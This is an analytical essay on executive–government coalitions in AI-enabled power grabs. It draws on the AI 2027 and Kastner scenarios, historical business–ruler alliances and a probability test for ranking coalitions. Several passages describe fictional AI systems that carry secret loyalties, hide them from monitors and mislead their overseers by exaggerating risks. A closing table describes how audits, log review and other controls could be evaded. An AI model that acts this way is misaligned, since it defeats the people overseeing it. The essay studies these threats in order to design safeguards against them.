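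In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against its makers. The White House is worried about the model and about how powerful the company has become. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest. The committee then votes six to four to slow down.

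Slowing down shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China, so the President looks for more computing power at home to protect that lead. He uses the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. It would be a very aggressive use of a law that mainly makes companies fill defence orders, and *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that the plan works only because the rival executives cooperate. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their computers. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged project.

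That exchange has everything a coalition between executives and the state needs. The executives supply the technology and give up their right to go to court, the check Anthropic used against the Pentagon in 2026. The President gives them a legal way to eliminate competition and oversees what is left.

By November the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that describes how OpenBrain's AI should behave. Formally approved committee orders outrank orders from any single project leader. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask for help plotting against the others. The AI is also supposed to refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later AI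 systems.

These rules exist because the members are afraid of each other. *AI 2027* imagines an executive who thinks he has to act before "the President decrees that the AIs be loyal to him personally". The President thinks it is crazy for an unelected chief executive to control so much, and plans to start with an executive order. Each has a defensible reason to move first. They hold back partly out of conscience and partly because they worry that allies would back out or that the AI would betray them. Another restraint is that OpenBrain has gone back to AI that reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide.

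The public gets only some indirect protection from this. Before the 2028 election, the committee has to decide who may use the AI, which is the world's best campaign adviser. Although several members are the President's allies and few support the opposition, the committee gives both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a dissenting member might go to the press. The Vice President wins. When voters ask him who controls the AI, he vaguely describes the committee as a group of experts and says Congress would be too slow to do the job.

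*AI 2027* does not expect this arrangement to last. Sooner or later, people would notice how much power the committee has and demand it back. If the members are divided, the AI will not serve only one side, and Congress could use the split to take control. But ambitious members could also purge or overrule the others and end democracy. *AI 2027* calls both outcomes plausible and suggests that the real struggle would probably be over in 2028, before outsiders could see who had won. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, describe *AI 2027* as ending in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is harsher than the original text, which leaves open whether the committee gives up control.

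I expect the safeguards for individual members to fail first, because a veto gives little protection to someone who can be removed from the committee.

 

The President is the most likely to remove other members, since he oversees the whole structure and some of them already work for him. He also has the strongest reason to change the rules before he leaves, because his seat is tied to an office with a fixed term.

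### A chief executive with a president in front

Alex Kastner wrote *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* for AI Futures Project in October 2025. It starts from the same fictional company, OpenBrain, but here the power-hungry chief executive acts before the government does and uses an unmonitored AI to make the company's later systems secretly loyal to him.

The President sets up an oversight committee here too, but too late. The chief executive loses his special access and gets one vote among many. This hardly matters, because the AI that the committee thinks it controls is working for him. When other members consider seizing power for themselves, the AI dissuades them by exaggerating the risks.

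The committee and the AI then lobby for a single national project, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to close OpenBrain's American rivals, which no company could do itself. The rival executives are suspicious and get permission to test OpenBrain's AI with their own, but their weaker systems find nothing. The President believes he is strengthening the country against China, but he is the chief executive's instrument, since he never learns what he is helping to build and gets nothing that the chief executive could not take back.

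His successor, a politician with close ties to the chief executive, wins in 2028 and begins as something closer to a partner. He makes the chief executive a special adviser, a role that Kastner compares to Musk's at the start of Trump's second term. Trump could limit Musk's authority within weeks, and Musk left within months. The fictional president cannot rein in his adviser, because the chief executive gradually replaces the other presidential advisers with loyalists. The chief executive ends up like a Japanese shogun, with the president as a powerless emperor. Chinese diplomats negotiate with the chief executive first and hold a ceremonial meeting with the president afterwards.

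The scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody else can reliably check what those goals are. Kastner admits that these two assumptions are in tension, and that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to doubt the first. The scenario also assumes that one company is well ahead. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over. They think the figure would be higher if it included small groups. These are guesses based on little evidence, as the tenfold range among colleagues shows.

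Readers mostly questioned whether the politics were plausible. One doubted that slightly biased media and slightly sabotaged opponents could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. This reader argued that it is hard to shift the balance of power far enough for a takeover without the losers noticing. Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its nudges to individuals all over the internet, and that the chief executive starts with some power and prestige. The reader had also underestimated how skilled the fictional AI was meant to be, and accepted that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed. So the disagreement is largely about how much political skill can achieve and how soon AI will have it.

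Another reader pointed out that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups but no evidence that AI can get specific powerful people to do specific things. A third worried that an AI able to hide one loyalty from its monitors could pass on other hidden goals. This is a problem above all for the chief executive because, as Kastner notes, a loyal AI and an AI that is using him would look the same from outside.

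A commenter on the AI Futures Project post asked for versions with a president in place of the chief executive, a power struggle inside the committee, or two or three equally capable companies. Any of these would be more informative about alliances than the original, because the politicians in Kastner's scenario never have enough power to bargain.

### The executive as a contractor

In other forecasts, the government wins. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicts a government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge into it "voluntarily" (the sceptical quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). They might work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes the big cloud providers.

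Under this plan the executive keeps a company and probably a fortune, but is not in command. Aschenbrenner thinks that a chief executive with private superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would be doing most of their work. He points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He trusts the government more because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries, whereas the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

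Aschenbrenner's argument against the chief executive also applies to the president. If automation lets a company head do without willing engineers, it will eventually let a president do without willing generals. Institutions have restrained presidents partly because presidents needed people to carry out their orders. Aschenbrenner says the project will be necessary "regardless of the Administration", but its danger depends heavily on the administration, and on whether Congress and the courts can still stop that administration once it has the only superintelligence.

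A merger on that scale may never happen. Buying out some of the world's most valuable companies would be very expensive, and it could drive away the people and remove the competition that made them successful. The government can get much of the same control through what researchers call soft nationalisation, in which the companies stay private and officials gradually take over the important decisions. Most of the steps have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. Officials could also require licences for large training runs, or approve a company's customers.

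The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) argues that soft nationalisation is already under way. It predicts that the government will ask first for information, then for a say over which models companies release, and then for secure versions built for military needs. The government would seize the labs outright only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government 30 days' access to a new model before release. Trump had also shown interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies.

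The article's best example is Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. The government temporarily restricted access to it after learning, reportedly from Amazon's cloud business, of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. Officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised the decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it.

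Whether soft nationalisation restrains an executive or creates a coalition depends partly on how the government makes its decisions. A published rule adds a check if an agency applies it to every company and a court can review it. If the White House decides privately, each executive has a reason to please the president before the next model is ready. The executive may still own the company in both cases, so ownership doesn't reliably show who controls the AI.

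### What automation does to the bargain

Today the AI executive and the political leader can each withhold something from the other. The executive also depends on engineers, and the leader on officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to help.

AI could remove these protections in stages. Once AI can do AI research, the executive no longer needs most of the engineers, and neither does a leader who has obtained the models and the computers. The executive's expertise loses value at about the same time. Once AI can run ministries, police cities and fight, the leader's human followers lose their leverage too. Whoever the systems obey would then need neither the partner nor the people who supported the partner. *AI 2027* says that AI could replace "even loyalists who helped them get into power".

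In all these scenarios, AI automates research before it has a large robot army, because software spreads faster than factories can build machines. Between these two developments, an executive may control superhuman AI researchers while a president still commands the only serious armed force. The president could seize the company without losing much if its engineers quit, since AI would be doing the research. The executive could use those same months to build a secret loyalty into the next systems. Both would know that waiting might be fatal, so the alliance could be most dangerous while it still looks balanced.

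What happens afterwards depends on whose orders the AI follows.

If the AI openly obeys the leader, the executive becomes a supplier whom the leader can dismiss. A sensible executive would therefore demand payment in advance, in money or assets abroad, since the leader's promises of later rewards would be no more reliable than Putin's were. The leader, in turn, would worry that the company that built the AI could have hidden something in it. Checking would take experts as good as the company's own, which gives the leader a reason to keep a rival company in business, at least until tests are good enough to find anything hidden.

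An AI that secretly obeys the executive leads to Kastner's ending. The president remains useful to the executive for a while, because judges, foreign governments and ordinary people recognise the office and would resist a businessman who gave orders directly. But the executive needs the office more than this particular president, and can try to help a more obedient candidate win the next election. The executive has to keep the AI's obedience secret only while human soldiers could still intervene.

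Joint control would best protect the partners from each other. The AI would act on important matters only when both agreed, and would refuse to help either change that rule alone. This could solve the commitment problem that ruined Russia's businessmen, because the AI would enforce the partners' promises to each other. *AI 2027* describes an extreme version, in which an American and a Chinese AI design a third system whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty. An executive and a president could want something similar. The public would then be less safe from both of them, because the usual quarrels would no longer break up the alliance. The partners would also have to decide who gets the president's share of control after an election, and it should go to the winner.

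AI that puts the law above any person would leave both partners dependent on institutions they do not control. It could do useful government work but refuse to rig an election or plant a hidden loyalty, much as a conscientious officer would. But someone has to say what the law requires. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much surveillance existing law may allow, and a leader can change laws or appoint the lawyers who interpret them. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could sit out a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, which works only if the country still has enough of them. It also notes that a chief executive could order the AI to make its successors personally loyal without clearly breaking any law, so a ban would have to be written first.

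### How late 2026 compares

Both fictional takeovers need one company to be clearly ahead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, and Kastner gives OpenBrain a lead of three to six months. In late 2026, several American companies have models good enough for the Pentagon, which is why the Pentagon could replace Claude within months. Mythos showed that a company can still get ahead in one important skill, and that officials will overlook a quarrel with the company to get access to that skill. But Anthropic was not the only supplier of anything for long enough to dictate terms.

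*AI 2027* predicted that the Pentagon would be quietly increasing its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. The Pentagon had signed agreements with four companies by July 2025, so it moved earlier than predicted and spread its business more widely. Six companies signed the September accord and kept their own computers, models and chief executives. Nobody has used the Defense Production Act to merge them. Trump would need the executives who lost out to go along with a merger, and Amodei has already shown that he would sue instead.

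Automation is further along in research than in government. AI systems do a growing share of the work at the leading companies, and The Cairo Review mentions an essay Anthropic published in June on how close its models were to improving themselves without people. But engineers still direct that work and can object to what their employers do. The police and the armed forces are still overwhelmingly human, so an executive and a president who formed an alliance now would need each other's followers.

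Competition among AI companies protects the country better against their executives than against a president. An executive cannot easily dominate a government that has three other suppliers, but a president who wants personally obedient AI needs only one supplier to agree.

In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team published a plan for the future it would prefer. Axios reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make the companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central agreement as a deal between the United States and China that each side could verify. Adding companies would not by itself stop a president who could choose among them. Foreign inspectors might help more, because they would not work for the president or the companies, but the president would first have to agree to let them in.

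## What the cases share and where they differ

In Kastner's scenario, a chief executive ends up ruling through a president. In the real cases, business leaders gained money, protection and sometimes authority over parts of the state, but none of them ruled through a head of government or displaced one. The table compares ten relationships in five countries. It includes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because how a government treats one supplier that refuses affects what the others will agree to.

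| Relationship | What each side gave | Kind of tie and how long it lasted | Who could hurt whom | Was a check weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and OpenAI's partners | Investment promises and donations; endorsement, later federal land | Increasingly contractual; since January 2025 | Trump can delay permits; OpenAI can fail to deliver the jobs | None identified |
| Trump and Musk | Campaign money and recruits; power over agencies | Personal; January to May 2025, looser since | Each could hurt the other, but Musk had more to lose | Yes, Congress's control over grants and agencies |
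| Trump and Huang | A share of chip sales; export licences and support for Huang's job | Personal, often by phone; since 2025 | Trump can refuse licences; a fall in Nvidia's shares would hurt American savers | Probably, the board's freedom to choose its chief executive |
| Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon | Investments, some in a Trump family company; chip approvals (no proven exchange) | Between families and governments; since 2025 | Trump can stop chips; Tahnoon can invest elsewhere | Possibly, because Congress did not know about the family investment |
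| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Claude; a contract worth up to $200 million | Written contract; July 2025 to February 2026 | The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic; Anthropic could sue | No alliance, and the refusal was itself a check |
| Trump and the accord's six signatories | Voluntary safety promises; political cover | Written but unenforceable; since September 2026 | Trump can investigate or stop buying; the companies can fund his opponents | None so far |
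| Yeltsin and the bankers | Loans and campaign support; shares in state companies | Personal, through formal auctions; 1995 to about 2000 | Both feared a Communist victory more than each other | Yes, parliament's ban on selling oil shares |
| Putin and the oligarchs | Staying out of politics; safety for their fortunes | Unwritten; from 2000, ending for Khodorkovsky in 2003 | Putin could jail them; they had no comparable threat | Yes, independent television |
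| Xi and technology founders | Obedience; a protected market | State control; continuing | Xi can block sales, listings and travel; founders can do little | Few checks existed |
| Suharto and connected firms | Poorly documented; official favour | Family and friends; up to three decades | Dependent firms lost value when Suharto seemed ill | Not established |

### What changed hands

Business leaders mostly gave rulers things that were expensive to provide, such as campaign money, loans or a share of revenue, and mostly received permission in return. A president gives up almost nothing by granting an export licence or having a word with a company's board, so he can threaten to withdraw the favour and demand more the next time. Huang, for example, agreed to hand over 15% of revenue from one chip and 25% from a better one.

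AI models were rarely part of the bargain. Musk brought money and recruits, Altman and his partners promised investment, and the deals with Huang and Tahnoon were about chips. Only Anthropic and the Pentagon argued at length over what a model would be allowed to do, and they failed to agree. AI executives have so far dealt with political leaders much as bankers and oil companies did. Nobody has yet seen an executive offer a president an AI system that obeys the president personally, the exchange Forethought's report gives most reason to fear.

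### Personal trust and written contracts

In the American cases, the arrangements that most weakened a check on power depended on one leader's trust in one person. Officials apparently gave the key orders at USAID orally, and Huang deleted his text messages. A judge, an auditor or a legislator can at least read a signed contract.

A written arrangement, though, protects the public only if someone outside it is able and willing to object. Yeltsin's government used formal loans and auctions to get around parliament, and the auctions went ahead even though they were rigged. Trump's 25% charge on chip sales is formally a tariff, but the company best placed to challenge it wanted the deal.

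Personal alliances also tended to end sooner. Musk's authority over federal agencies lasted about four months, while OpenAI's Ohio lease is supposed to last 20 years. Suharto's friends did well for decades, but only because he stayed in office that long.

Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) usefully looks beyond personalities. The British think tank calls the government and the big technology companies "frenemies" in a ruling coalition much older than Trump's presidency. In 2018, for example, former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The commission recommended that the state pay for most AI research and that companies and universities carry it out. Biden's 2023 order on AI roughly matched what the industry had lobbied for. It mainly regulated harmful uses and did not make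 companies disclose their training data. After Musk fell out with Trump, the companies still got an AI plan that promised them faster permits and more electricity.

This is good evidence that the industry does not need the president's friendship to get favourable policies. But most of it concerns ordinary lobbying, which the definition of an executive-state coalition deliberately excludes. Common Wealth's broad coalition also cannot explain why the same administration rescued one AI executive's career and tried to ruin another's company.

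### Who could hurt whom

Every ruler in the table could seriously hurt an individual business leader, although American courts limited the damage. GIS Reports names trade policy and law enforcement as two powers that no corporation can match. A president can also use government purchasing as leverage over companies he has no quarrel with. When Trump made federal contracts conditional on ending diversity programmes, Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped its staff diversity targets and Meta shelved a $150 million racial-equity fund.

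Business leaders did best when the government needed something that only they could supply. SpaceX kept its contracts after June 2025 because NASA had no other American spacecraft to carry its astronauts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* points out that even Hegseth, who told military contractors to cut off Anthropic immediately, gave his own department six months to stop using Claude. This kind of need protects a company better than it protects the person in charge. Russia jailed Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, even though it still wanted the company's oil.

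A government can also restrict a finished AI model. In June 2026 Washington temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which shocked Europe, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* The columnist Ross Douthat concluded in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) that if economies come to depend on models made and regulated in America, the US government will control the on-off switch. An American AI company with customers worldwide may therefore have a worse exit option than its foreign revenue suggests.

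### Bremmer's fusion argument

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that a few technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence, which he called a "technopolar moment". He returned to the idea in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Technopolar Paradox*, which opens with Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea. Bremmer thought that this wartime decision belonged to governments.

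Bremmer has more recently argued that state and technology power are fusing. He had once described Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as utopians who wanted technology to make governments obsolete. By 2025 he thought they were trying to capture the state instead, partly because companies cannot develop AI or biotechnology on a large scale without government support, and partly for ideological reasons. Thiel had said he did not believe freedom and democracy were compatible, and Musk had called for a "modern-day Sulla", after the Roman dictator. Bremmer feared that public institutions would end up serving a narrow technology elite. In China he saw companies serving the Communist Party, but he thought the two systems were becoming more alike in practice because neither put much weight on consent or accountability.

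The companies have the resources to matter. The Council on Foreign Relations puts private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. It also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

Musk's months at DOGE fit Bremmer's argument best. A technology executive paid for a campaign, and his recruits then made decisions that Congress had assigned to others. The White House accord fits the argument more loosely. Görgen (2026) argues in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that Trump's signature turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. Sheikh Tahnoon holds both political and business power, but he belongs to a ruling family that went into technology, so nobody from the industry captured his state.

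Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the worst fit. The government was using public power against a leading AI company that was resisting closer integration on the government's terms. Bremmer could reply that the military and the industry still drew closer together, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take Anthropic's place. But that would be a fusion in which the Pentagon chose its partners, not one in which technology leaders captured the state.

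Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group, has since put more emphasis on the president. *State capitalism with American characteristics*, part of its 2026 risk report, describes Trump's dealings with business as "personal and transactional". Most American firms carry on as usual, but winning approvals and exemptions increasingly requires access to his inner circle. Playing along is economically rational because resistance is costly. The report does not name Bremmer as its author. In March 2026 he interviewed Thomas Wright, a Brookings Institution fellow, who warned that if an AI company took a wrong step, officials could partly nationalise it or "burn it to the ground", according to GZERO Media (2026). That August, Bremmer (2026) argued in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* that almost nobody was governing AI.

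None of this retracts the idea of fusion, but the emphasis on Trump fits the later cases better. Trump himself negotiated a percentage of Nvidia's sales and claimed he was represented at its board meeting. If state and company are merging there, the president is gaining at least as much control over the company as it is over him.

### Wooldridge's and Drezner's objections

Wooldridge (2025), in *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'*, answered Bremmer by name. The seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, and Wooldridge found it striking how little political influence they had in comparison. Wooldridge called DOGE "sound and fury, signifying very little". Musk already seemed to be out of the president's inner circle despite his campaign spending.

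Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, had objected to the 2021 version of Bremmer's theory in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He thought people underestimated how much capital depends on the state, the reverse of the dependence Marxists emphasize. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and then had to accept European rules for running it. American chip controls went ahead even though they hurt Apple and Intel. China preferred to let TikTok shut down rather than allow its sale to an American company. Drezner accepted that some multinationals can exert power for a generation or two. But scholars had heard similar predictions about corporations in the 1970s, and decades of research found that corporations had not transformed world politics.

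China and Russia fit these objections best. Xi stopped a record share sale and Putin jailed the owner of one of Russia's biggest companies, and neither faced serious retaliation. Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale in 2026 was almost a repeat of Drezner's TikTok example.

DOGE is the worst fit, although Wooldridge thought it proved his point. He was right about its savings, but an executive can lose an alliance quickly and still do lasting damage through it. USAID closed, humanities grantees lost their money, and DOGE staff kept their access to Social Security records after Musk left.

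Both men wrote too early to judge most of the American cases. Drezner wrote in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and saw "harbingers of doom" for Meta. Four years later, Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord. Wooldridge published on 26 May 2025, ten days before the public quarrel that seemed to vindicate him, but also before Musk returned as the largest spender in the midterm elections.

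EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* takes a more convincing position between Bremmer and his critics. In its account, big technology companies have structural power, meaning they shape the conditions under which governments act, even though the state is not retreating. Drezner's argument is good for predicting who wins an open fight, but less useful for predicting what an executive will gain while the ruler still finds the alliance convenient.

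### The 2017 OpenAI emails

Executives may want control for themselves and use politicians when it suits them. The best evidence for this comes from a struggle inside OpenAI more than seven years before Stargate.

OpenAI was a small nonprofit, but by the summer of 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they understood as AI better than humans. They and Musk, their main backer, agreed to create a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. In an email about the board he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of 12 to 16 people, on which he would eventually have about a quarter of the influence.

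On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, and they saw no sense in giving Musk the same opportunity.

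Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts about Altman. In the same email, reproduced from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns, and they credited Altman with acting as a counterbalance to Musk. Musk broke off the talks that day and left OpenAI's board the following February.

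The emails show what two colleagues feared Musk might do, which is weaker evidence than Musk's own plan would be. OpenAI also selected the emails and published them in December 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. On the same day, OpenAI announced that Altman would give $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

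In another email, from July 2017, Brockman outlined a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and finally to a "Government project (when: ??)". He evidently expected the state to get involved at some point, whatever the founders wanted. Executives who believe this have a reason to befriend politicians early, even if they have no wish to rule.

Musk fits this view best. He wanted control of OpenAI and started a competitor after failing to get it. He supported Democrats until 2022, then bought influence with Trump and disowned Trump's movement after it lost Congress. Andreessen changed sides too. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* describes him as a former fundraiser for Democrats who spent $5.5 million to elect Trump in 2024 and helped Musk recruit for DOGE. Both men may also have sincerely changed their minds, and their donations alone don't show otherwise.

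Of these executives, Amodei least fits the description of a partner to political leaders. Agreeing to Hegseth's terms would have been far more convenient than refusing them. In November he proposed a law that would let the government stop his company from training a model, which weighs against the cynical reading that he refused in order to protect his own control over Claude. Two months earlier, he had said he was uneasy about private companies controlling AI and suggested joint governance rather than control by the government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*).

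The people in the emails have not publicly given up the principle. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The jury found that Musk had sued too late. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) says this finding left open how far a nonprofit may restructure after making promises to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal. Brockman, who had warned Musk about a dictatorship, later became one of the biggest donors to a president's super PAC. He may see no contradiction, because donating to a politician does not give anyone control of OpenAI's models.

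### One president, weak AI and missing records

Six of the ten relationships involve Trump or his administration, so some of the patterns may be due more to him than to AI executives. A president who disliked personal deals, or who cared less about share prices, might have treated Huang and Musk very differently. The foreign cases are only a limited check on this, because Russia in 2003 and Indonesia under Suharto had much weaker courts than the United States.

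The rulers who won their fights with business leaders did so because prosecutors, police officers and officials obeyed them. The cases cannot show who would win if AI built by the executive's company did that work, or whether an alliance would become more stable once neither partner needed many human followers. The stability of such alliances matters for deciding whether to rank coalitions separately.

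Quiet alliances are also harder to study than failed ones. Lawsuits exposed the OpenAI emails, the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic and DOGE's use of ChatGPT. Huang described his bargaining with Trump because Congress questioned him, and Gusinsky's contract became public evidence after he fled and went to court. Partners who stay on good terms have little reason to reveal what they promised each other. The public did not learn of the Tahnoon-backed investment in World Liberty, for example, until a year after the deal. The frequent quarrels in these cases may therefore make such alliances look less stable than they are.

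## Should a ranking list the coalition as a separate candidate?

In August 2025 Daniel Filan asked Tom Davidson on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, about the same as his estimate for AI itself taking over, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a company leader would have to do something egregious, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, and the plan would then have to work. He was uncertain about both steps and put each at about 40%. Together they give 16%, which is close enough to 10% for a guess this rough. But he then said that a coup could come from a company or from the government, so perhaps he should add the two chances together.

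Adding them gives the right total only if no coup belongs to both groups. A coup by an executive and a president together does.

### Counting joint attempts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period an AI executive has a 3% chance of taking power alone, a head of government has a 5% chance of taking power alone, and the two have a 4% chance of taking power together. At most one of these outcomes can occur, so the chance that one of them does is 12%. A ranking's entries may not add up to 12%, depending on where it counts the joint attempts.

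| Treatment of joint attempts (invented numbers) | Executives | Heads of government | Coalition | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under both partners | 7% | 9% | no entry | 16% |
| Leave them out | 3% | 5% | no entry | 8% |
| Count them under the senior partner, the leader in three cases out of four | 4% | 8% | no entry | 12% |
| Give them their own entry | 3% | 5% | 4% | 12% |

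The wording of the questions can lead experts to leave out joint attempts or count them twice. An expert asked "How likely is a company coup?" probably imagines a chief executive acting alone, and then imagines a lone president when asked the next question, so neither answer includes joint attempts. If the expert is instead asked how likely it is that an AI executive will be among the people who take power, and then asked the same about a president, both answers include every joint attempt.

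Counting joint attempts under the senior partner gives the right total but can mislead a reader who wants to know how much safer the country would be if no AI executive ever took part in a power grab. The answer is 7 percentage points, assuming the leaders in the joint attempts would have failed without their partners, but the reader might take it to be 4 from the table's third row.

Surveys of AI risk have a similar problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used a classification that puts each risk in the single most relevant category, although the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". Using one category per risk keeps the list tidy,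 but the overlap means the probabilities shouldn't be added up.

The answer matters because the experts in the same survey thought power centralization was one of only five risks with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical safeguards in place. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable political harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. The survey ranked risks, but the experts were not asked who would centralize power.

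### A test for a separate entry

A pair deserves its own entry if its chance of succeeding together is greater than the sum of its members' chances of succeeding alone. If an executive and a president made separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded could not be higher than that sum, so a pair that exceeds it must be gaining something from working together.

In one hypothetical case that passes this test, a company is a year ahead of its rivals and the armed forces are still mostly human. The chief executive alone would have a 2% chance of taking power, because the government could seize the company first. The president alone would have a 5% chance, because the other companies' AI is too weak to replace reluctant officials. Together they would have a 20% chance, well above the 7% their separate chances add up to, so the pair should have its own entry.

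In other cases the leader needs AI but no particular executive, as when a president openly insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that this could work without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. Suppose four companies could write the software and at least one would accept the contract. The president's chance might be 15%, and an executive's chance alone 2%. Recruiting the most enthusiastic of the four executives might raise the president's chance to 16%, because the work would go a little faster. That is less than 17%, the sum of their separate chances, so the ranking should list the attempt under heads of government and treat the executive as a supplier.

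Whether a pair passes depends on what "alone" means. A president always has officials, a budget and the ability to buy things, so the fair comparison is with what the president could do using the best replacement for this executive, including a company that cooperates only under legal pressure. If "alone" meant having no AI supplier at all, almost every pair would pass.

The test also fails when the chances are high. If a president would succeed 60% of the time and an executive 45%, a pair would have to succeed more than 105% of the time, which is impossible. The test also leaves out how likely anyone is to try. A pair that would succeed 20% of the time but has a 5% chance of trying adds one percentage point to the total. A president who would succeed 5% of the time but has a 40% chance of trying adds two, and should rank higher.

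Analysts can't measure these chances because no alliance has made an attempt they could learn from. But in late 2026 several companies can supply the Pentagon, so most pairs of an American president and an AI executive would probably fail the test. A pair could pass if the executive's company had a long lead or a crucial skill that its rivals lacked.

### What the partners add to each other

The best reason to list the coalition separately is that a partner can change the odds at both of Davidson's steps. An executive would have fewer qualms about building what the commander-in-chief openly asks for than about planting a secret loyalty, and nobody would have to hide the result from future tests. If the chance of each step rose from 40% to 60% (again, invented figures), their product would rise from 16% to 36% without any improvement in the AI.

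That 36% applies only if the alliance forms, which may be unlikely. But it is hard to get the number by adjusting the estimate for either partner alone, because the president's authority makes the executive's plan easier and the executive's technology makes the president's plan work.

Another reason to list the coalition separately is that rankings help people decide which safeguards to build, and a safeguard that works against either partner alone may be useless when the two work together.

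### Forethought's safeguards, one by one

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It is more confident about some, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, because nobody can remove them "unilaterally". That reason does not apply to an executive and a president who agree to act together.

| Forethought's safeguard | What colluding leaders could do | What might still stop them |
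|---|---|---|
| Written rules for how the AI behaves | Rewrite them with the government's blessing | Public objections, if the company has to publish the rules |
| Limits in government contracts | Amend the contract | A law that sets the same limits |
| A veto for each side over dangerous projects | Both say yes | Nothing in the contract |
| Training the AI to refuse, and reviewing its logs | Order a version without these limits | Employees or outside reviewers who can see the logs |
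| Audits for secret loyalties | Give the company the auditors' tests in advance | Auditors whom neither partner appoints |
| Security against insiders | Overrule the security staff | Separate teams that must each approve a change |
| Attempts by a test team to stage a mock coup | Bury the results | A duty to report the results to legislators |
| Openness about what the AI can do | Classify the information | Opposition legislators, allied countries, whistleblowers |
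| An independent company board | Threaten the company's licences or contracts | Directors willing to bear the cost |
| Sharing strong AI with other institutions | Restrict it on national security grounds | Courts and legislators who already have access |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Give every supplier the same order to obey the president | A supplier that refuses, if the president cannot replace it |
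| Dividing control of military AI among many people | Redesign the chain of command | Human officers, or judges with a veto |
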